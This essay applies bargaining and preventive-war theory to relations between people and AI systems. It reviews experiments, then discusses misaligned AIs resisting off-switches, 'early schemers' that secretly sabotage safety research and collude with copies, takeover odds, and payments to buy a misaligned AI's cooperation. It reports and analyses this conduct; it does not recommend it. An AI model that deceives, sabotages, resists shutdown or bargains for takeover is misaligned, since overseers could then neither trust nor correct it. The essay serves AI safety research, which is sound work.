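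Brinkmanship can also increase what B has to give A. B can ignore A's threat to start a war that would hurt A too. But A may be able to take a visible step that carries only a small risk of war, which Schwarz and Sonin compare to shooting over someone's head. A would be willing to carry out that smaller threat, and to repeat it. In some cases, A can extract everything B would save by avoiding war.

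Another difficulty is that a missed payment doesn't always mean bad faith. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) models an aggressive country that asks for concessions every round and can't see how hard they are for the other side to make. If it accepted every excuse, the other side would always have a reason not to concede. Yared found that the aggressor must sometimes fight a temporary war to discourage false excuses. An agreement that stops payments when the recipient breaches it also needs a rule for missed payments, and that rule may involve some fighting.

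### Outside guarantors

Civil wars are hard to settle when the terms require one side to disarm. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that between 1940 and 1990, negotiators settled 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. Two countries can make peace and keep their armies, but rebels usually have to hand in their weapons and live under the government they fought. If disarming lowers their chance of winning a new war from 50% to 10%, the government can break its promises without much fear that they will fight again.

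An outside power can replace the threat that the rebels give up. In Walter's cases, talks always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the treaty and usually failed if none did, whatever the combatants' goals or ethnicity. But outside powers may choose to step in where peace is already likely, so this contrast probably overstates the effect of a guarantee. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether a settlement needs forceful guarantees.

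A guarantee depends on the guarantor's willingness to fight for someone else's treaty, perhaps years later. Former enemies can rely less on outsiders if each keeps some power of its own. Chadefaux cites research by Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell, who found that peace after civil wars had better prospects when the settlement shared or divided military power.

### Giving the other side power on purpose

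In the nineteenth century, most Western societies gave the vote to people who had never had it, and the new voters soon used it to redistribute wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why the rich didn't pay the poor not to revolt instead. Their answer reverses the roles in their account of coups. The poor could threaten a revolution only now and then, such as during an economic crisis, and they knew that the rich would stop paying once the threat passed.

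Suppose the threat of revolution is real in one round out of ten, as often as the government was weak in the earlier example of separatist war. With δ at 0.9, payments made only under threat are again worth at most 1.9 rounds of the country's wealth to the poor. If a revolution is worth four rounds to them, these temporary payments are not enough to prevent it. But if the poor have the vote and use it to take half the wealth every round, they get the equivalent of five rounds. They accept the vote instead of revolting, and the rich keep half the wealth instead of losing everything.

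Giving the poor the vote reverses the usual advice, which is to give a rival only what it can't turn into power. That advice suits a giver who fears that the recipient will come back stronger and ask for more. The poor were about to grow weaker, and they worried that the payments would stop. The vote let them secure the payments themselves, whereas a transfer without power would have left them dependent on the goodwill of the rich.

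In both remedies, the rising side gives up power to reassure the declining side. Chadefaux's model states this in general terms, and when a crisis is about to end, the rising side is the rich. Giving power to the declining side makes the coming shift smaller. At Munich, power went to the side that was already growing, which made the shift larger. Before choosing the form of a transfer, the side making it has to know which way power would move without it.

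A payer can still choose the wrong terms or refuse to offer any. If the smallest workable reform would let the new voters take everything, the rich gain nothing by granting it. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that Nicholas II of Russia and Louis XVI of France resisted compromise because they expected each concession to strengthen the opposition for its next demand. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, notes that commitment problems also help bad institutions survive. Reform might make a country richer, but rulers who give up power can't count on anyone to compensate them afterward.

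Elites may also share power or rights for reasons other than fear of revolution. *Why do elites extend property rights (2024)* calls that fear perhaps the leading explanation for the spread of secure property rights, but offers another, that elites extend those rights to unlock investment. Acemoglu and Robinson also published a correction to the mathematics of the original argument's first proposition, which *Democratization as a Continuous Choice (2020)* examines.

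Sometimes money is enough to prevent a revolution. If the poor in the example could threaten a revolution in five rounds out of ten, payments made only under threat would be worth 5.5 rounds to them, more than the four they expect from revolting. The rich could then keep the vote to themselves. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, from the University of Exeter, describes a model that separates the two cases and argues that the ruling elites of nineteenth-century Britain and Prussia held off democracy for a time with concessions on trade.

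## What laboratory games and the historical record show

Real leaders may not reason as the models assume, and the historical record seldom shows whether they did. In a laboratory, researchers can set the odds, the costs and the length of the game, and pay participants according to their results.

### Fighting more because the game will go on

People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The models predict the opposite when a power shift is coming, because a longer future gives the declining side more to lose. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this prediction in 2009 with 72 students.

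In each round, a pair of students bargained over a prize worth 1. The rising player, A, made an offer, and the declining player, B, could accept or fight. If B fought, each player lost 0.2 and a computer drew a winner, who took the whole prize for as long as the game lasted. A had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance in later rounds. After each round, the chance of another was 30% for half the students and 70% for the other half.

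In the longer game, B could expect 2.13 from fighting at once and at most 1.56 from peace, so it should have rejected every first offer. In the shorter game, B could expect only 0.8 from fighting, and it should have accepted any offer of 0.73 or more.

Every student played each of the others in the session once, then again in a second round. In the first round, B fought about equally often in both games. In the second, B rejected 63% of first offers in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one, a gap that chance could fairly easily produce. Many of the offers were too low to be a good test, since A offered only 0.63 on average in the shorter game. Among offers of 0.7 or more, B rejected 61% in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. The students moved toward the prediction with experience but remained far from it.

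The experiment did not show whether the commitment problem caused the fighting. In both games, A was equally unable to promise restraint and power shifted by 40 points. The games differed only in length, but this also changed how much the players lost by fighting relative to the stakes. Their combined losses were 28% of the expected total in the shorter game and 12% in the longer one. Students may have fought more in the longer game because they lost a smaller share by fighting, without considering A's growing strength. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Kai Quek therefore removed the commitment problem in one condition but kept the power shift.

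### Giving the rising side a way to keep its word

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) made the same kind of comparison in *Preventive Wars*, with students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, each with a prize of 10 tokens. B has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second. A fight at either stage cancels any earlier deal, costs each player 5 tokens and gives the winner all 20. Fighting in the first stage is therefore worth an average of 11 tokens to B. A can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the model predicts war.

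In one condition, A's promise about the second stage was binding because the computer carried it out. Other conditions changed the odds or the cost of fighting, or let the players talk or get to know each other. Each session lasted 20 rounds, and players usually had a new partner each round.

| Condition | Participants | Prediction | How often B fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | War | 57% |
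| A's promise is binding | 70 | Peace | 44% |
| B starts with a 70% chance of winning | 80 | Peace | 41% |
| Players chat before each round | 80 | War | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 80 | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 40 | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 40 | War | 72% |

The binding promise is the cleanest test because it leaves the odds, the costs and the power shift unchanged. It reduced fighting by 12 percentage points, whereas the model predicts a fall from 100% to zero. Part of the shortfall arose because A promised less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42% of games, and B fought in 60% of those. But B also fought in 32% of the games in which A promised enough.

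The ability to make a binding promise didn't help A, which earned 3.6 tokens a round with it and 3.7 without it, while B's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. If A had needed to pay even a small fee for an outside guarantor, it would have done better without one. Rising powers may therefore not gain enough from such arrangements to seek them out.

Caution and a sense of fairness may explain why there was so much peace in the baseline, where the model predicts none. Fighting gave B 11 tokens on average but carried a one-in-five chance of losing 5, so a cautious player could reasonably prefer a sure 10. Ten tokens was also half of the total, which may have looked fair. Even so, when a fight cost only 1 token and was worth 15 to B, B fought in 65% of the games in which A offered the full 10, compared with 8% when a fight cost 9 tokens.

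B had good reason to be suspicious of A. In the baseline, A offered an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and less than half a token in the second. A also announced a plan for the second stage, but B seems to have ignored it.

Free conversation worked better than the binding promise, a result the model can't explain. Many pairs settled on an equal split, with A giving either 10 tokens and then nothing, or 5 in each stage. When A opened with 5, B fought 31% of the time after a chat and 66% in the baseline. Accepting 5 makes sense only if B expects more later, so conversation seems to have made some unenforceable promises believable. But the stakes were small, with a typical student earning about $10 for an hour, and it is hard to know how far such trust would survive if a mistake could end a country's independence.

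### Whether people use their new strength

In the survey experiments in Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind*, Americans read about a dispute in which the United States was either losing or gaining power. When it was losing power, larger shifts made respondents more worried about the other side's promises and more willing to use force. When it was gaining power, most did not want to take advantage. A public promise to respect the existing division of territory reduced the effect of a large shift, even though nothing enforced the promise. Tingley connects this to a widespread belief that countries should act consistently with what they have said.

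This suggests that declining powers may fear more exploitation than a rival's public would demand. But the survey respondents gave up nothing by being generous. The students in Nanjing, who had money at stake, kept nearly all of the second prize, though most had already given away most of the first.

In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) found that rising players were more aggressive than declining ones. In each of 21 periods, two players could share a prize equally or challenge each other for it. A challenge shrank the prize and divided what remained according to strength, and the rising player's strength grew from 20% to 80% over the game. In theory, the declining player should challenge in the first eight periods and the rising player in the last eight. Declining players challenged less often than predicted, though the difference was statistically clear only when the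 prize grew from period to period. Rising players challenged more often than predicted when the prize stayed the same or shrank.

A challenge in this game does not stop the shift in power, and the declining player gains from challenging only by being stronger in that period, so this result is not evidence against preventive war. The experiment shows how people use temporary strength, and that they fight most when there is less to share each time.

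### Games played by language models

Researchers have also begun to run conflict games with language models as the players. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each round, a model could attack or do nothing, and it gained the most by attacking a rival that did nothing. War broke out in 65% of the basic two-player games, in 42.5% of games when the models could exchange messages, and in every game when the models were told there would be exactly ten rounds.

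GPT-5's games ended in war 96% of the time across all conditions, while Anthropic's Sonnet had no wars in the basic game or the one with messages. Power never shifted in any of these games, so the results are evidence about the temptation to strike first, not about preventive war. Chupilkin lists shifting power as a subject for later work.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Their options ranged from total surrender to nuclear war, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. This is limited evidence that language models won't make concessions, because 21 games is a small number to spread over seven scenarios and the setting mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. The crises also combined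 several pressures, including fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival, so nobody can tell from them how a model would respond to a power shift alone.

### Measuring a shift that leaders expect

Statistical studies of real wars have a different problem. Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, while most data record the power it turned out to have. If a preventive war succeeds, the expected shift that caused it never happens, so it doesn't appear in the data.

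Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) forecasts each state's future power and uses the forecast to stand in for what leaders expected. As a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a rising state may also provoke its neighbors in other ways, such as by making new demands before it has grown.

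Oil discoveries cause shifts in power that are closer to accidental. A government that strikes oil will be richer and better armed once the oil flows, so rebels who wait will face a stronger opponent. Bell and Wolford (2015), in *Oil Discoveries, Shifting Power, and Civil Conflict*, use new deposits as a sign of a government's future power. They argue that a discovery can raise the risk of civil conflict before anyone exploits the oil, but only in poorer states, where the revenue would change the balance between the government and its opponents. The timing matters because once the revenue arrives, people may be fighting over the money itself. Governments choose where to explore, however, so these shifts aren't entirely a matter of luck.

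Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major wars between states and estimates that 29% were preventive, pre-emptive (begun in the belief that the other side was about to attack) or both. That is far below A. J. P. Taylor's claim about the great powers before 1918. Graham Allison, who popularized the phrase "Thucydides Trap," found war in 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. The two counts don't conflict, since Lindley's is the share of wars with preventive or pre-emptive motives and Allison's is the share of rivalries between rising and ruling powers that ended in war. Neither gives the chance that a particular power shift will lead to war.

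### The shifts that left no war to count

The chance that a shift in power leads to war is hard to estimate because governments try to avoid dangerous shifts. Suppose 100 states could each build a weapon that would sharply improve their odds against a rival. Seventy never start because the rival would notice and attack. Twenty accept concessions and give up the weapon. Ten go ahead in secret, and their rivals discover and attack four of them. A historian who studied only the ten programs would conclude that such shifts lead to war 40% of the time, while one who studied all 100 states would conclude 4%. Yet all 100 shifts might have led to war if the rivals had seen them coming and been unable to prevent them through deterrence or concessions.

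Chadefaux gives demilitarized zones as one way that states bargain away a shift in power before it can lead to war. When such bargains succeed, power shifts look safer in the data than they are, and researchers have few dangerous shifts to study. Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid shifts from economic growth "exceedingly rare" in *An Economic Theory of War*.

Researchers can also miss evidence for the theory in the historical record. A researcher who looked only at actual changes in power would find no shift behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq and might count that war against the theory, even though fear of a shift helped cause it.

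A study's results also depend on how long a period it covers. A study that compares this year's shift in power with next year's wars would miss the delayed wars that Krainin predicts in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015).

### Concessions that change the odds

In all the bargaining experiments with a power shift, B's chance of winning fell by an amount the researchers fixed in advance, whatever A or B offered. The experiments therefore test whether people fight to stop a coming shift, but not whether they will make concessions that would let a rival demand more. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let players choose their own strength in an arms race experiment, but players gained it by stocking weapons, not through concessions from a rival.

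Abbink and colleagues suggest extending their preventive war game so that a player's current gains add to its future military strength. They guess that this would cause more wars than a fixed shift in power does. Fearon's model of bargaining over territory suggests the opposite, at least for small concessions. An experiment could test which is closer to how people behave by comparing two concessions of equal value, only one of which improves the rival's odds of winning a war. The statistical studies can't make this comparison because they don't distinguish power gained through a rival's concessions from power gained through a state's own growth.

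A planned experiment comes closer to testing transfers that shift power. Dong and Huang (2026) registered the design for *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* in March 2026. In it, closer economic ties enlarge the total to be divided but also speed up the rising side's growth. They expect moderate ties to lead to war, and very close ties to keep the peace because the declining side can then threaten severe sanctions. In some versions the players will choose how close the ties are, so the size of the power shift will depend on their decisions. But economic ties can make both sides richer, while a transfer of territory takes from one side exactly what it gives the other. Even clear results would not show whether people give way to salami tactics as readily as Fearon's model predicts.

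## Who is gaining power in a bargain between people and an AI

In the laboratory games, the researchers told both players whose odds were about to improve. Between people and an AI system, it isn't obvious whose odds are improving. Depending on the answer, giving an AI computing power or legal rights could make the coming shift smaller, as extending the vote to the poor did, or larger, as the concessions at Munich did.

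### People as the declining side

In a July 2025 paper, Goldstein treats people as the side losing power. The argument covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. It leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little threat, and much stronger ones because they would have little reason to bargain with people.

Between those extremes, the AI's chance of winning a conflict would tend to rise. Models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, and developers have a financial reason to keep adding them. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. AI systems also help build their successors, so each improvement could speed up the next. People who foresee this shift have a motive for preventive action, such as shutting the AI down while they still can. Goldstein adds that the AI may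 expect this and strike first.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this mutual suspicion as a simple game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain from a confrontation, the only equilibrium is for both sides to attack. But neither player can offer the other anything, so the game describes the danger a deal would have to remove but doesn't rule one out.

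Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability may be among the most dangerous shifts, and cites Fearon's finding that rational sides can bargain their way through continuous ones. But that finding offers limited reassurance about smooth progress, because it concerns power that shifts through concessions. Growth from added computing power comes from outside the bargain, so Powell's inefficiency condition is the better test. Krainin also showed that a steady rise in power can rule out peace if it lasts long enough.

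People might lose unusually little by acting preventively against an AI, in which case even a small shift in power could rule out a deal. But Powell's model assumes that the winner keeps the prize from then on. A company that shuts down its own AI doesn't stop its competitors from building the next one. A single developer therefore has less reason to act preventively than governments that could act together.

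### How fast the balance is moving

Goldstein's evidence on scaling and sudden abilities dates from 2020 and 2022, and the paper's examples of AI improving AI come from a 2023 list. Much better evidence on self-improvement came in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

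The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Forecasters still changed their minds because of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate the part of the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026)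 concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

Speed matters in Powell's framework because a declining side can get concessions only while the shift is under way. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning a conflict with AI systems today and will end up with a 60% chance. A conflict destroys 20% of the prize in every round, and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. Fighting now is worth 7.2 to people. If their chance falls in two equal steps, peace could be worth up to 7.4 to them, and a deal is possible. If progress is twice as fast and the whole fall happens in one round, peace is worth at most 7.1, and no deal can satisfy both sides. Nobody knows the real odds, but a faster pace can rule out a deal even if the shift ends at the same point.

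METR's figures measure ability, which isn't the same as a chance of winning. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them if it needs what they supply or if they can damage it. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need only a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If they can't damage the AI, trade can leave them better off than before only if the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. This assumes that a quarter is also enough to sustain the human work the AI relies on. An AI that could run its own power plants and chip factories would lose nothing without people. To end up better off than before, they would then have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce.

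Growth directly weakens the second source of leverage. Damage worth 10 is half the output of an AI that can produce 20, but only a tenth of the output of one that can produce 100. Mohseni defends the separate assumption that an AI needs people less as its capability grows, but the model doesn't prove it. A doubling of progress on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about when AI systems could do without human technicians and supply chains.

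Measurement is also getting harder. METR (2026) found that the length of the software tasks leading models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. Goldstein had expected this kind of trouble because nobody can convert a test score into a chance of victory. People and an AI could therefore disagree about how far the balance of power has shifted, as well as whether either can be trusted.

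### Two bargains that are themselves power shifts

In two of the disputes Goldstein expects, the deal itself would shift the balance of power. One is over whether an AI may improve itself. An AI would want this right because greater ability helps with almost any goal, and people would want to withhold it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because permitting limited self-improvement also permits a limited shift in power.

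A limited shift in power isn't always a reason to refuse a bargain, since demands can subside when defense dominates. But self-improvement looks more like offense dominance. An AI could use each new ability to gain the next, so every concession would make the following demand harder to resist. People would also need a way to tell whether the AI had stopped at the agreed limit.

The other dispute is over an off-switch, which moves power toward people. An AI might resist one because it can't pursue its goals while off. If the AI is the rising side, accepting the switch is a version of Chadefaux's remedy, in which the rising side gives up strength to reassure its rival. But it is hard to accept a reliable switch only in part. An AI with a 30% chance of winning might give up ten percentage points in return for good terms. A switch that always works reduces that chance to zero and leaves the AI,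 like the state that gives up its river bank, with no way to enforce the terms it was promised.

If an AI is already losing power, the switch only speeds up the decline. Goldstein's own proposal avoids these difficulties by capping capability growth and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. A cap reduces the shift in power at its source and requires the consent of every leading developer, but not the AI's.

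### The early schemer as the declining side

The roles reverse for an early schemer, a misaligned AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have a good chance of taking control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) illustrates this with a story. In March 2028, a company's newest model has automated software engineering. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly obeys and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. In December the company deploys a more capable model, also misaligned, and an AI takeover eventually follows. The first model does not attempt a takeover itself, and the company never learns that it was misaligned.

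That first model could have offered to demonstrate its own misalignment, stop its sabotage, point out security holes or reveal the signals by which copies of a model can cover for one another. Any of these might have kept the company from deploying its successor. But their value doesn't last, because the company stops depending on the model's work once a better one replaces it, and researchers don't need its confession once they can read a model's motives for themselves.

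The model could instead hold out and hope to benefit from a successor's takeover. A successor would have to win and then be willing to serve the earlier model's goals, and Redwood Research doubts that an early schemer could count on this. The successor may have different goals. It might reward the earlier model for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance because the successor doesn't exist yet. The earlier model could also try to shape the successor's training, but it would have to succeed at alignment where its developers just failed, and do so in secret with less feedback. Redwood Research makes a possibly dubious comparison to people who betray a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will reward them, which has had mixed results.

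People gain power in this bargain, and their promise is the one in doubt. Suppose a model reveals every weakness it has planted in return for a payment next year. The company fixes the weaknesses, then retrains or retires the model. When the payment is due, the company gains nothing more by making it. Rebels in the civil wars Walter studied faced the same danger when they handed in their weapons.

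The sale also shifts power. A security hole is useful to the AI only while people don't know about it, so disclosing it is like giving up a border fort. The AI could reveal such holes one at a time, but its first admission that it is misaligned gives away a lot at once. Even opening negotiations is risky for the AI, because by default only the company will remember the conversation.

Both accounts can be right at the same time. AI systems as a group may be gaining power relative to people while each particular model loses power relative to both people and later models. An early schemer and its developers would then both be losing power relative to later AIs, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

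Who is gaining power depends on whether later models would serve the earlier one's goals. Suppose an early schemer has a 1% chance of gaining control alone and a later AI has a 30% chance. If the later AI would certainly ignore the early schemer's goals, those goals have a 1% chance of prevailing without a deal. If there is an even chance that the later AI would serve them, that figure rises to 16%, and the early schemer has more reason to wait, as a rising state would. Redwood Research suggests changing major parts of the training between generations so that misaligned models are less likely to share goals. A model that cares mainly about itself gains little from a similar successor anyway. Still, a developer that reuses most of its data and methods has less reason to assume that its models don't share goals.

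### How long the window stays open

A deal with an early schemer is useful only if developers can't get the same help without one. While their safeguards work almost perfectly, they can get honest work without offering anything in return. Later, the AI may become so capable that it expects more from a takeover than a company could credibly offer. If one leap in ability separates these situations, developers will go straight from not needing a deal to being unable to make one. There might also never be a time when a deal is both useful and possible, if the first AIs coherent enough to keep a bargain are already strong enough to take over.

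In Redwood Research's story, nine months pass between the two models. If progress were twice as fast as in the story, that would shrink to four and a half months, which is very little time to discover that a model might be scheming, agree on terms and convince it that it will be paid. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach about that level in 2027, so the window for a deal would close about a year earlier than in the story.

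The window for a deal may stay open longer if the AI is risk-averse, because it could accept a deal even when it had a substantial chance of taking over. Goldstein's cap on capabilities would weaken the motive for preventive action and, by deliberately slowing development, also give people longer to make deals with models that are still weak.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A developer can change what an AI wants by retraining it, which no government can do to a rival. It can also run thousands of copies and choose what each one sees. It could make each copy a different offer and learn the smallest offer that any of them accepts, without any copy knowing about the others. The first formal results to stop holding are those that assume both sides know the odds. Powell's proof that conceding beats fighting in a one-round bargain requires an AI that knows its true situation,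 and researchers have planted false beliefs in models by training them on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. An AI that does AI research may be harder to fool, because it needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful and can use that knowledge to judge how difficult a piece of evidence would be to fake.

The commitment problem still arises despite this difference, because it requires only that one side will later gain by breaking its word. Retraining makes the problem worse, since people who broke a promise to an AI could also train it not to object.

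States usually bargain through one government, and AI systems may have no equivalent. Goldstein argues that they could fight without one. Separate systems could disrupt human governments as guerrillas do in a civil war, or gradually learn to pool money and punish defectors with cyberattacks. But numbers alone don't give them power. Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling in which twenty people fail to overpower one man with six bullets because they can't coordinate. He suggests building AIs with varied designs so that they would also struggle to coordinate.

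Divided AIs would be weaker in a fight and harder to settle with, since a deal with one wouldn't bind the others. Powell's condition still works for a bargain with a single AI, if its odds account for what the other AIs would do. Mohseni's result applies even if AI variants don't cooperate or know about each other. If variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned variants last only as long as people reliably sanction the misaligned ones, for instance by retiring them.

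The human side is divided too. A company can pay an AI out of its own funds, but it can't bind governments, competitors or later generations, so it has no authority to promise a share of the distant future. A government that took the risk seriously might also forbid the company to negotiate with a system the company knew to be misaligned. Fearon's assumption of a single rational actor therefore fails for both sides. The bargaining range can still be calculated using the payoffs of whoever is making the deal, but the result may change. A company that profits from releasing its next model may accept a power shift that humanity as a whole would refuse, much as the governing faction in Powell's analysis preferred a war that was bad for its country.

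States also tend to outlast their governments, whereas a developer may retire a model within months. A model that cares only about its own continued operation, and has a 30% chance of still running next round, has a discount factor of at most 0.3. Its developer's might be 0.95. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that such unequal patience can lead to a fight even when both sides agree on the odds. The gap closes if the AI cares about something that will outlast it, such as the welfare of animals. It can then value a payment that comes after its retirement, as long as it believes people will pay.

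## How large a payment an AI would need and when it becomes dangerous

Even an AI that trusts people to pay will compare their offer with what it expects to gain from a takeover. Davidson (2023) argued in *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* that a misaligned AI will help AIs take over only if it judges that this serves its interests better than cooperating with people. A large enough payment should therefore persuade it to cooperate, but may also give it enough money or computing power to take control.

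### An AI that values every unit equally

If an AI is risk-neutral in resources, has a 50% chance of taking over everything, and gets nothing if it fails, an attempt is worth half of everything to it on average, assuming the struggle destroys nothing. Half is then the lower end of the bargaining range, so people would have to offer more than that.

Thornley and MacAskill point out in *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) that such an offer would give most of the universe to whatever the AI happened to want, such as paperclips. The AI might not believe the offer, and if it did receive half the universe, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

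This AI would need a large payment even for a small favor. Suppose people want it to settle a mathematical question that matters for safety, and the answer would lower its chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. The payment is useful to the AI only if it doesn't take over, since otherwise it would have everything. People would therefore have to promise it 1/51 of the universe, or almost 2%.

### Whether one payment leads to the next

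If we ignore the cost of a fight, a risk-neutral AI would stop asking for more once its share of all resources was at least as large as its chance of taking over *while it held that share*. The division would then be stable, as in Fearon's model.

The following numbers are illustrative. An AI with a 10% chance of takeover wants at least 10% of all resources. If holding 10% raises its chance to 25%, its next demand will be at least 25%. The table continues this series and compares it with a case in which resources add much less to the AI's power.

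| Demand | Each 10 points of resources add 2 points to the AI's chance | Each 10 points of resources add 15 points to the AI's chance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 12% | 25% |
| Third | 12.4% | 47.5% |
| Fourth | 12.5% | 81% |
| Fifth | 12.5% | 100% |

When resources add little power, the AI's demands settle at 12.5%, only slightly more than it first asked for. When they add a lot, the AI has everything after five payments. For an AI that starts with a 10% chance, the demands stay below 100% only if each 10 points of resources add less than 9 points to its chance. Nobody has measured how much resources would add to a real AI's chance, and the amount would depend on what the AI received.

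The AI might accept much less than 10% at first, like a rival that acts satisfied while it grows stronger. In the second case, a gift of 3% would raise its chance of taking over from 10% to 14.5%, so it would do better to take the gift and ask for more later.

### The $394 offer

Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, whatever else the AIs end up valuing. Such an AI would rather have $40 for sure than an even chance of $100 or nothing. As an example, they use the utility function

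*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of the payments it expects. Utility measures how much the AI values an outcome, and the AI chooses whichever option has the highest utility on average. Having nothing gives it a utility of 0, $100 gives it 0.63 and $394 gives it 0.98. The whole universe gives it 1, which is barely more than it gets from $394.

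Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over and would be left with nothing if it failed. An attempt then has an average utility of 0.5. Suppose also that the AI sees only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−0.01*x*) to be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so *x* must be more than 100 × ln 51, which is $393.18. The smallest sufficient whole-dollar offer is $394. The same AI would settle the mathematical question for $1.99.

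In general, let *p* be the AI's chance of taking over, *q* the chance it sees of being paid if it cooperates, and α the coefficient that measures its risk aversion, which is 0.01 in the example. The payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[*q*/(*q* − *p*)].

Dividing α by 10,000 multiplies the payment by 10,000. With α at 0.000001, the AI needs about $3.93 million. Thornley and MacAskill give $3.94 million, which is 10,000 times the rounded $394.

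| Chance of takeover | Chance of being paid | Risk-neutral AI | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 20% of everything | $22 | $218,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% of everything | $81 | $811,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 83% of everything | $179 | $1.79 million |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of everything | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 60% | 51% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

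The payment an AI would need depends on the gap between its chance of being paid and its chance of taking over. If a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no sum is large enough, because even the universe has a utility of only 1. In the $394 example, the gap is one percentage point, so a payment that raised the AI's chance of takeover by slightly more than that would lead the AI to prefer a takeover. If the AI saw a 90% chance of being paid, the gap would be 40 points.

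An AI may also want control because it fears a disaster that a takeover would let it prevent. Thornley and MacAskill consider a 20% risk of such a disaster, which a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success would cut to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of holding money that could soften the harm. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a disaster it can do nothing about, slightly below the 10% it would face by rebelling. A payment of $394 is again enough, provided money can offset some of the harm.

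An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI in the example would cooperate, but one about seven times as risk-averse would try to steal.

### Whether training can produce such an AI

Developers might have to pay an AI $394 or half the universe, depending on whether training works. Thornley and MacAskill suggest giving the AI real choices, such as $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10, and training it to choose according to the utility function. Developers would then pay out the winnings and let the AI spend them. They could train on prizes below $1,000 and test whether the AI chose similarly with prizes of up to $100,000.

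*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such training carries over to larger stakes. Thornley, who worked on both papers, and MacAskill report that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomical ones. The models were small, with about eight billion parameters, and chose between described gambles rather than real chances to take over. A misaligned AI that understood the training's purpose could also pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real chance to take over.

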